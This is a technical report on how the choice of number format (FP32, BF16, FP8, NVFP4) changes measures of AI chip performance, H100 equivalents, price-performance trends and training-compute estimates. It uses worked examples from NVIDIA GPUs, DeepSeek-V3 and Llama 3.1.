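Before Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, an analyst could calculate TPP from any tensor-core row of a chip's data sheet and get the same answer, as with the H100 and Blackwell. Blackwell Ultra's TPP is 1.5 times as high in NVFP4 as in the wider formats, and Rubin's is 2.2 times as high in FP8 and NVFP4 as in BF16. The highest TPP for these newer chips therefore describes their performance only in some formats.

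This matters most for training, because a run gains nothing from operations in a format it can't use. A laboratory that trains in BF16 gets at most 64,000 TPP from a Rubin GPU with an official TPP of 140,000. The same GPU might deliver nearly all its TPP to a company serving a finished model in NVFP4, so no fixed conversion rate between formats can be right for both users. Precision scaling laws, which relate bit width to the quality of the resulting model, are a more direct way to find the rate for a given job.

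US regulators have replaced a unit like this before. Their earlier measure of computer performance, composite theoretical performance, included operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that several government departments had concluded the unit could no longer keep up with changes in computer design. Systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors scored as high as specialised supercomputers that mattered far more for national security. The government switched to a new formula, adjusted peak performance.

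### H100 equivalents

Numbers like 10²¹ FLOP/s mean little to most readers, so many datasets and forecasts state computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e). This is more informative than counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined capacity of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer TPUs are faster.

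Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's "peak number of dense 8-bit operations (FP8 or INT8)" by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU comes out at about 2.3 H100 equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the format is now widely used for inference and for training at major laboratories.

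According to the same page, using a different bit width or TPP would usually give the same ratios, since speed tends to rise as bit width falls. That holds for most chips sold so far, but not for the newest. The next table rates one GPU in H100 equivalents on five bases.

| Basis for the conversion | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general cores | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
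| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| TPP, highest value | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Operations in the fastest format | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.7 |

A million Rubin GPUs could therefore be anything from 1.9 million to 17.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's basis gives 8.8 million, and BF16 training performance gives 4 million. Because NVIDIA cut Blackwell Ultra's integer speed, using INT8 instead of FP8 would make that chip worth only about 0.17 of an H100. Using the PCIe version of the H100 as the reference would raise every FP8 ratio by about 30%.

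Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Measuring capacity in 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations would probably change that total little, because the chips that dominated sales until then run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. As Rubin GPUs are added, the 8-bit total will grow faster than the 16-bit one.

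Epoch AI's data on chip users defaults to H100 equivalents, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but its 2026 price-performance series uses TPP. Blackwell Ultra is worth 2.5 H100s in 8-bit operations and 3.8 in TPP, so dividing a capacity from one dataset by a price from the other gives a wrong answer.

Forecasts tend to define their units more vaguely. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines H100 equivalents by converting the "processing performance" of AI-relevant computing capacity into a number of H100s. The phrase echoes the export rules, which would point to TPP, but the definition doesn't name a number format. This hardly mattered when the forecast came out in April 2025, because the ratio of Blackwell to H100 performance is the same in any tensor-core format they share. For the forecast's later years, when Rubin and its successors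 make up much of the stock, the choice of format makes a factor-of-two difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects computing capacity by world region, draws heavily on the AI 2027 projections, so it has the same ambiguity.

### Memory and links between chips

All four units measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* makes the same point about Huawei's Ascend 910B. That chip had a third of the H100's speed at a third of its price, so the two offered the same number of operations per dollar, but operations are "only half the story" because AI work also depends on moving data.

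The omission has become large for inference, especially for AI agents, which need a lot of memory because they carry long histories from step to step. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips to computing speed, described by its researcher Jason Li in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 GPU at about 25 times an H100 for agents, compared with 2.5 times in 8-bit speed. It also gives a Blackwell Ultra GPU in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an 8-GPU server, because the rack links more GPUs together.

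The index is modeled, but measurements from a benchmark of coding agents point the same way. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported that a GB300 GPU supported 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, a 41-fold difference. The effect is smaller across all the chips in use. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have shown only the 2.6-fold growth.

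### How large is the export gap?

The export rules are a good test of how much the choice of unit can change a policy conclusion. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT compared the TPP of the fastest NVIDIA GPU on sale in the US with that of the fastest one NVIDIA could export. Under the 2025 controls, the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, a cut-down chip for China. Allowing H200 exports would shrink the gap to 3.54-fold, the same as under the 2022 rule, when NVIDIA could still export the H800.

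The 3.54 ratio between the B300's TPP and the H200's depends on counting the B300 in FP4. Multiplying the ratio by the H200's TPP of about 15,800 gives 56,000, which corresponds to 14 PFLOP/s at 4 bits. That fits a standalone B300, since the rack version does 15 PFLOP/s and Epoch AI puts the GPUs in NVIDIA's racks about 10% above the standalone versions. In FP8 or BF16, a standalone B300 would have a TPP of only about 36,000, or about 15 times the H20's and 2.3 times the H200's.

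The choice of format raises both gaps by roughly half but does not change the proportional fall between them, because the H20 and H200 have no 4-bit tensor cores and the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP in any format they share. The finding that H200 exports would remove most of the gap is therefore much firmer than the estimate of either gap.

The remaining gap is smaller or larger in other units. Blackwell Ultra is 1.2 times as fast as the H200 in FP32 on general cores, and about seven times as fast in operations per second when each chip uses its fastest format. The benchmark gap for coding agents is a factor of 41, far larger than any of these, so a buyer of H200s would be much further behind in serving agents than in training a model in BF16.

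The gap is also smaller per dollar, where the B300 had 5.16 times the TPP of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. These ratios also include the 4-bit advantage, and would be about 3.3 and 1.7 in 8-bit terms.

The comparison covers only the chips NVIDIA may export, but a restricted country can also buy chips from other companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Huawei's Ascend 910C as only marginally weaker than the H200. A Chinese company able to buy the 910C was therefore never 23.6 times behind per chip. But Huawei's production was about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025, so most buyers were limited by the number of chips, which a ratio between single chips doesn't measure.

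### Which unit for which question

| Question | Suitable unit | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| How fast could this chip run a particular training job? | Dense operations in the format the job uses | A mixed-precision job uses several formats |
| How have chips improved over many years? | One fixed format, FP16 or FP32, with general and tensor cores kept consistent | Misses gains in formats that developers have since adopted |
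| Does a chip fall under US export controls? | TPP, from the highest dense value | Several thresholds apply, and density counts too |
| How do chips with different fastest formats compare overall? | TPP, calculated in each format | The highest value may come from a format the buyer can't use |
| How much AI computing capacity does a company or country have? | H100 equivalents, with the format stated | Rubin counts for 4.0 in BF16 and 8.8 in FP8 |
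| How many users or agents can a cluster serve? | Measured output on that workload | Results change with the model, the software and the number of users |
| What does a maker's headline speed mean? | Operations in the fastest format | Not comparable with a chip whose fastest format is wider |

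## How the choice of format sets the price-performance trend

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, usually given in FLOP/s per dollar. Analysts plot it against the chips' release dates and fit a line, which forecasters extend to estimate how much computation a future budget will buy. Published trends for GPUs imply doubling times of about one to five years. The number format and the type of core made the biggest difference to these results, though the analysts also used different chips, prices and dates.

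### Two chips, five trends

The simplest price-performance series has two chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues track NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. The C870 did 0.35 TFLOP/s and launched at about $1,500. The B300 costs about $55,000, a price they estimated from the multi-GPU version.

1. Choose a format and a type of core, and look up each chip's dense speed. On its tensor cores, the B300 does 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16. The C870 has no tensor cores and no 16-bit circuits, so its FP32 speed has to stand in.
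2. Divide by the price. The C870 gives 0.23 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the B300 gives 41 billion.
3. Divide the later figure by the earlier one. The gain is 175-fold in 18 years.
4. Convert the gain to a yearly rate. The natural logarithm of 175 is 5.17, and 5.17 / 18 = 0.287. Growth is e^0.287 − 1, or 33% a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.287 = 2.4 years.

With more chips, a regression replaces the third step. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance against release year, and the slope of that line replaces 0.287.

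The next table repeats the calculation with five dense speeds of the B300. The prices and the C870's speed stay the same in every row.

| B300 speed used | TFLOP/s | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Gain since the C870 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general cores | 75 | 1.4 | 6-fold | 10% | 7.1 years |
| TF32, tensor cores | 1,125 | 20 | 88-fold | 28% | 2.8 years |
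| BF16, tensor cores | 2,250 | 41 | 175-fold | 33% | 2.4 years |
| FP8, tensor cores | 4,500 | 82 | 351-fold | 38% | 2.1 years |
| FP4, tensor cores | 14,000 | 255 | 1,091-fold | 47% | 1.8 years |

Switching from general cores to tensor cores adds 18 percentage points to the yearly growth rate, more than any other step in the table. Going from TF32 to BF16, or from BF16 to FP8, doubles the speed but adds only about five points, because the doubling is spread over 18 years. In a four-year series, the same doubling would add about 19% a year. Changes of format therefore distort short series most, including trends fitted only to recent years.

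### Chips, prices, inflation and dates

The choice of chips also changes the slope of the trend, though usually by less than the choice of format. In 2022 Epoch AI fitted FP32 trends to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance had a doubling time of 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers had used to train well-known models. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved towards better GPUs over time, which would speed up the trend without faster progress in the hardware.

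Some analysts keep only the best chip at each date, but they define "best" differently. Epoch AI picked the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month and found a slower trend, with price-performance doubling every 2.95 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues picked the GPU with the highest average speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64 in each year, whatever it cost. The FP16 speed of those chips grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for all the data-centre GPUs. But their prices grew 23% a year instead of 15%, so their price-performance improved two to three percentage points a year more slowly.

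The chip with the best price-performance also changes with the format, so a "best chip" series in FP32 would follow different products from one in INT4, a 4-bit whole-number format. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best FP32 price-performance of the hardware used for machine learning. In INT4, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon.

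Prices are harder to find than speeds. Large customers negotiate data-centre GPU prices privately, and NVIDIA typically announces no retail price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs, and their trend line explains only about half of the variation in those prices. Google offered its TPUs only for rent at the time, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the July 2023 rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

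In its 2023 analysis, Epoch AI also converted FLOP/s per dollar into total FLOP per dollar by assuming that a chip lasts two years, or about 63 million seconds. Multiplying every chip's figure by 63 million raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, though the slope would change if chips were assumed to wear out faster now than they used to.

Correcting for inflation makes progress look faster, because a dollar was worth more when the older chips were sold. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025. Correcting for this raises the C870's price to about $2,300 in 2025 dollars and shortens the BF16 doubling time in the table from 2.4 years to 2.2. Epoch AI corrects for inflation, while Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted so that readers can apply the price index they prefer.

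The start date also affects the trend, especially when the early data are sparse. Epoch AI dropped every GPU from before 2006, partly because most had no published theoretical speed.

### Three trends from one set of GPUs

The research group AI Impacts showed early on how far the format could change a trend. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, tracked the cheapest price per FLOP/s in three ways:

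- FP32 on general cores
- FP16 on general cores
- FP16 multiply-adds, which include the work of tensor cores

Bergal used release prices and street prices, both in 2019 dollars. Release prices are what manufacturers asked at launch. Street prices came from a website that collects current offers from online shops, and included about 38,000 price points for 352 GPUs. She removed the cheapest 5% of street prices in each short period to exclude one-off bargains that no AI developer could have relied on. For each series, she then took the lowest price per FLOP/s in successive periods, which were 10 days long for most series, and fitted an exponential curve to those minimums.

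The lowest release price per billion FP32 FLOP/s was $0.03 from 2017 onwards. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a GPU cheaper by this measure, and nobody claimed the money.

The next table shows the yearly fall in price that AI Impacts found and the price-performance doubling time that each fall implies. The last column lists the doubling times that Epoch AI attributed to AI Impacts in 2022.

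| Measure | Release price, yearly fall | Implied doubling time | Street price, yearly fall | Implied doubling time | Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17% | 3.7 years | 13% | 5.0 years | 4.4 years |
| FP16 | 26% | 2.3 years | 21% | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| FP16 multiply-add | 46% | 1.1 years | 40% | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

Epoch AI's doubling times don't match either set of prices, apparently because of a conversion error. If the price of a FLOP/s falls 26% in a year, a dollar buys 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much, so price-performance grows 35% a year and doubles in 2.3 years. Treating the 26% as growth in price-performance instead gives ln 2 / ln 1.26 = 3.0 years, the figure in Epoch AI's table. The same mistake gives the other two figures, ln 2 / ln 1.17 = 4.4 years and ln 2 / ln 1.46 = 1.8 years.

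The error is largest for the fastest trend, where a 46% fall in price means 85% growth in price-performance. Once the error is corrected, the 2.3-year doubling time of Epoch AI's FP16 series agrees with AI Impacts' release-price figure for FP16. In FP32, Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years is still shorter than AI Impacts' 3.7 or 5.0 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who used FP32 speeds and reported that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year. They also reported that speed grew 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which gives a 24% rise in price-performance (1.23 / 0.99 = 1.24) but only a 20% fall in the price of a TFLOP/s. The gap may only reflect a logarithmic way of stating growth rates, but a forecaster who copies the 24% needs to know whether it is a rise in price-performance or a fall in price.

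AI Impacts preferred the street prices and rounded its headline figures to a tenfold fall in price every 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and 5 years for FP16 multiply-adds. It cautioned that the fast trends might reflect half-precision arithmetic "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, without any deeper technical progress.

A rough calculation supports that reading. If a series jumps once, in the middle of a window of T years, the jump adds about 1.5 × ln(size of the jump) / T to the fitted yearly slope. AI Impacts' two FP16 series cover about 5.3 years, from September 2014 to January 2020, and NVIDIA introduced tensor cores near the middle of that window. In the charts, certain GPUs with tensor cores appeared to beat the rest by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, which would add 1.5 × ln 3.2 / 5.3 = 0.33 to the slope. With release prices, the actual difference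 in slope between the two series is 0.32. So a one-time change in chip design can account for nearly all of the gap between doubling times of 2.3 and 1.1 years.

### Epoch AI's FP32 series and its author's second thoughts

In 2022, Epoch AI had FP16 speeds and prices for 91 of its 470 GPUs. The FP16 price-performance of those 91 doubled every 2.3 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.6 years. This was not significantly different from the FP32 trend, so Epoch AI used FP32, the format with the most data, for the rest of the analysis.

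Using FP32 was reasonable for measuring a slope over 15 years, but the test behind that choice was weak because its interval was wide enough to also fit a trend much faster or slower than the FP32 one. Even if price-performance improves at the same rate in both formats, its level can be very different in FP16. A buyer who moves from FP32 to FP16 gets that difference at once, and an FP32 trend leaves it out.

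Epoch AI also noticed that AI Impacts had found a much faster trend for FP16 multiply-adds. The calculation above suggests that most of the difference arose because AI Impacts included tensor cores in that series. Epoch AI instead suspected that the cause was fitting a curve to a running minimum with only nine points, which are too few to trust the exact rate.

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2022 analysis, later wrote that FP32 was just not the right thing to look at in modern machine learning, and that he and his co-author had known this at the time. The analysis had led him to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought and that most progress came from spending more money. He still thought spending was the larger factor, but now believed that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law, which he took to mean a doubling every two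 years. He worried that readers without a background in machine learning had drawn the wrong conclusion.

Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up covered 47 chips commonly used for machine learning, including Google's TPUs, and this time reported formats and core types separately. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and FP32 price-performance every 2.1 years. Lower precision gave a separate one-time gain. On average, tensor cores ran FP16 about 8 times as fast as the same chip ran FP32, which Epoch AI rounds to "roughly 10x" in its summary.

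At a doubling time of 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress. That eightfold average is rough, because only eight chips in the dataset had tensor-core FP16 speeds and Epoch AI excluded from the comparison any chip that was no faster in the narrower format. With so few chips, it didn't fit a growth rate to the tensor-core speeds. A forecast based only on the 2.3-year doubling time would have missed the eightfold gain, and there was no fitted trend to show whether the ratio was still rising.

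### One series or two

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT fitted the trend that Epoch AI had left out, by combining speeds from general and tensor cores into one series. For each GPU they took the fastest dense speed in a given format on either kind of core. Their FP16 series uses FP32 speeds up to 2015, the general cores' FP16 speed in 2016, and tensor-core speeds from 2017 for chips that have tensor cores. Their FP32 series switches to tensor cores in 2020, when TF32 was introduced, so its later points are speeds for 19-bit multiplications.

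| Format | Growth in speed per year | Speed doubles every | Growth in speed per dollar | Speed per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 cores | 40% | 2.05 years | – | – |
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 cores | 20% | 3.79 years | – | – |

The study's headline doubling times of 1.43 and 1.67 years measure speed per chip. They would overstate the growth in price-performance, because the average release price rose 15% a year. FP16 speed per dollar doubled about every two years.

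FP64 improved most slowly because NVIDIA gave it less of the chip. Among the fastest GPUs, FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The B300 has so few FP64 cores that the study leaves it out of its series for GPUs with many FP64 cores. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic have therefore seen much less progress than AI developers buying from the same company.

Del Sozzo and colleagues quote Epoch AI's growth rates for speed as 36% a year in FP16 and 28% in FP32. Their own FP16 rate is 62%, 26 percentage points higher than Epoch AI's. Counting sparse speeds raises their rate to 73% and the gap to 37 points, but 11 of those points come from comparing a sparse series with a dense one.

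Joining general and tensor cores in one series raises the slope because the joined series includes a jump, as in AI Impacts' data. Epoch AI's FP16 series for general cores has no jump in 2017, and a series for tensor cores alone starts after it. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit support and tensor cores together raised FP16 speed about tenfold. A tenfold jump in the middle of an 18-year series adds 1.5 × ln 10 / 18 = 0.19 to the slope. Subtracting that from the fitted slope of 0.48 leaves 0.29, or about 34% a year, close to Epoch AI's 36%.

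The match is partly coincidental, because the two datasets also contain different chips. Epoch AI's covers 170 devices from several makers, while the MIT study's covers only NVIDIA's data-centre line. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to both the choice of chips and the grouping of cores, but don't say how much each contributes.

The two studies differ less on speed per dollar than on speed alone. In FP32, the MIT study finds that speed per dollar grew 31% a year and Epoch AI finds 30%, while in FP16 the figures are 41% and 30%. The FP32 figures are close because the MIT study's data-centre GPUs gained speed faster than Epoch AI's wider mix of chips, but their prices also rose faster. In Epoch AI's figures, speed and speed per dollar grew at almost the same rate, which implies that prices hardly rose.

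One argument for a joined series is that companies training neural networks run their matrix multiplications on tensor cores as soon as they own chips that have them, so their options did improve sharply in 2017. Another is that general and tensor cores share space on the same chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA can remove FP64 cores to make room for tensor cores, as it did in the B300. A series for general cores alone would record the loss of space but not what the space was used for.

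The objection to joining two number formats in one series is that it turns a one-time change into a growth rate. NVIDIA, for example, can introduce tensor cores only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject Huang's law for extending a similar one-time change, yet their own FP16 series switches from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. They argue that earlier GPUs could only emulate FP16, so their FP32 speed was also their true FP16 speed. This is a good reason to use the series to describe past performance, but it doesn't justify extending the trend to 2030.

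One-time gains have kept coming, from the first tensor cores in 2017 to FP4 in 2024, so a forecaster who excluded every jump as unrepeatable would have been too pessimistic several times. But the supply of such gains looks limited, since number formats can't shrink much below 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the same rate.

A joined series is the better record of what an AI developer could buy, but it is a poor basis for projections. Growth in one format since tensor cores arrived is a safer starting point. NVIDIA's first GPU with tensor cores, the V100 of 2017, did about 125 TFLOP/s in FP16. The B300 does 2,250 in 16-bit formats, an 18-fold gain in eight years, or about 44% a year. That rate is based on two flagship chips and still includes gains from larger tensor cores and a second die in the package, but it is well below 62%.

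### The published trends side by side

The table below gives the doubling times of speed per dollar, which is the quantity most forecasts need, next to those of speed alone.

| Series | Format and cores | Speed doubles every | Speed per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, release prices | FP32 | – | 3.7 years |
| | FP16 | – | 2.3 years |
| | FP16 multiply-adds, with tensor cores | – | 1.1 years |
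| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| | FP16 | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32, then TF32 on tensor cores | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| | FP32, then FP16, then FP16 on tensor cores | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

AI Impacts' figure of 1.1 years is lower than the others because its series covers a short period, with the arrival of tensor cores in the middle. The other series that include tensor cores cover 18 years, so the same event changes their slope much less. All the other figures in the last column lie between 2.0 and 2.5 years, although they are based on widely different formats and cores.

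The agreement between these slopes is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the series start around 2006 or 2007, long before lower precision mattered, and those early years keep the slopes similar. The slopes also don't determine the level of price-performance. Two forecasters could both assume a doubling time of 2.5 years and still differ 15-fold in the computation they expect from a given budget, if one starts from the H100's FP32 speed on general cores and the other from its FP16 speed on tensor cores.

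### The chart that many readers see

Many people see these data on the website Our World in Data. As of March 2026, its chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still measured FP32 performance per 2024 dollar, with an update due in October 2026. The chart includes only GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train models with more than a billion parameters. The data come from Epoch AI's hardware dataset, which takes speeds from manufacturers' data sheets and release prices from news reports and price archives.

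Our World in Data chose FP32 to keep comparisons across hardware consistent. Almost every GPU since 2006 has a published FP32 speed, so using it avoids decisions about when to switch formats and how to treat sparsity. Our World in Data cautions in the notes under the chart that AI training now typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so real performance may be higher than the chart shows.

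The drawback of using FP32 has grown with each generation of chips, because FP32 speed on the general cores has almost stopped rising. It rose only 1.2-fold from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI's price data imply that a Blackwell Ultra GPU costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Price-performance in FP32 therefore fell by about a quarter, while in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores it rose by about half. Judged only by FP32, NVIDIA's newest chips look like worse value than the old ones, but for AI work they are better value in every format that developers use.

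In November 2026, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still stated that GPU speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, citing Epoch AI's 2022 analysis of FP32 performance. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead measures total processing performance (TPP) per dollar, weighted by how many of each chip companies bought. Epoch AI estimates that this measure has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

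## Estimating training compute from chips and time

Few companies publish how much computation they used to train a model, so analysts usually have to estimate it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. An analyst can count the operations the model needs, or multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed. Number formats matter only in the second method, because the analyst has to pick a speed from the chip's specification sheet.

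### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, it does about one multiply-add for each of its parameters (another name for its weights), or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs about twice as much. It does one multiplication of the same size to carry the error back through the layers and another to calculate the gradients. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

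training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

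The number format doesn't appear in the formula, because a model needs the same number of multiplications whether the chips do them in 32 bits or 4 bits.

The formula leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. The difference is larger for DeepSeek-V3, for which the formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token and *How DeepSeek Did It* reports 250 billion, 13% more.

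The main obstacle to counting training operations directly is that developers often treat the numbers of active parameters and training tokens as proprietary. Chip counts and training times leak more easily, so outsiders often use them to estimate the training compute of the newest models.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method uses a different product:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation

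Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

1. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the cluster provides 2.33 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
2. At the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. At 40% utilisation, the estimate is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With the 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same steps give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate doubles even though the chips, the days and the 40% are unchanged. Only one of the two estimates can be right for a given run, and knowing that the run used FP8 isn't enough to tell which.

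### Where the 40% comes from

The utilisation in this formula is usually model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens a chip processes per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the chip's peak FLOP per second.

Suppose each H100 in the example does 396 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. That is 40% of the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 20% of the 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the estimate is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with either peak. An analyst who knows a run's measured utilisation, and the peak it refers to, can therefore ignore the format. The estimate goes wrong when the analyst takes 40% from other runs, where it meant 40% of a 16-bit peak, and applies it to an 8-bit peak.

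Outside estimates nearly always take their utilisation rate from other sources. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were uncertain which rate was best. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives 30–50% for large distributed training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. These ranges almost certainly describe mostly 16-bit training. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), written by DeepSeek engineers, no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3.

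Chips fall short of their peak performance mostly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. In DeepSeek's measurements, chips spent about 2 of the roughly 20 seconds in each training step waiting for other stages of the calculation. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor groups for communication. Hardware failures matter less. A GPU failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, and Erben and colleagues estimate that these failures caused a 1% loss of utilisation.

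Running the multiplications in 8 bits doesn't shorten most of these waits. Utilisation would stay at 40% of the higher 8-bit peak only if the whole job ran twice as fast, so it tends to fall as formats get narrower.

Monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" differently, to mean the share of time a chip is busy with any task. This can be close to 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak arithmetic rate. In that case, using the monitoring figure in the formula would roughly triple the estimate.

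### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek trained it largely in FP8 and published the inputs to both methods. The main training run took about 2.66 million H800-hours, and the H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100 in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. At those speeds, the chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit formats or 1.9 × 10²⁵ in FP8. The table shows three versions of the model count divided by each of these totals.

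| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| Attention to earlier tokens only | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| The whole attention grid | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

The last two rows differ because some engineers count the whole attention grid, even though a language model uses only the half that relates each token to earlier ones.

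DeepSeek's engineers reported utilisation of 38.9% and 43.7% for the two ways of counting attention FLOPs. They said they had calculated both figures from the BF16 peak, although much of the arithmetic ran in FP8. The figures are consistent with their other measurements, in which a cluster of 2,048 GPUs processed 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU hours.

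A reader who knows that DeepSeek used FP8 might multiply 39% by the FP8 peak and get 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the right answer. A commenter in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, made nearly this mistake. They combined an FP8 speed of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2.8 million H800 hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%, which multiply to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only about 1.5 times too high because the assumed FP8 speed was well below the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of the chips DeepSeek used, which offset part of the error.

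More careful methods can make the same error. Erben and colleagues advise using the chip's peak performance for the number format the run used, with utilisation typically between 20% and 60%. For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, that gives a range of 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is at the very bottom of this range, and the top is above the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

They also suggest combining the two methods with a harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. With 40% of the FP8 peak, the hardware estimate is 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its harmonic mean with the formula's 3.3 × 10²⁴ is 4.6 × 10²⁴. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so it would be better to find out why the two estimates disagree.

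Llama 3.1 405B gives a 16-bit comparison. Lockwood notes that Meta trained Llama 3.1 in BF16, and the software developer Simon Willison reports 30.84 million GPU hours for the 405B model. At the H100's 16-bit peak, that is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies 35% utilisation. Each chip did about 342 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic in the Llama run and about 343 TFLOP/s in the DeepSeek run.

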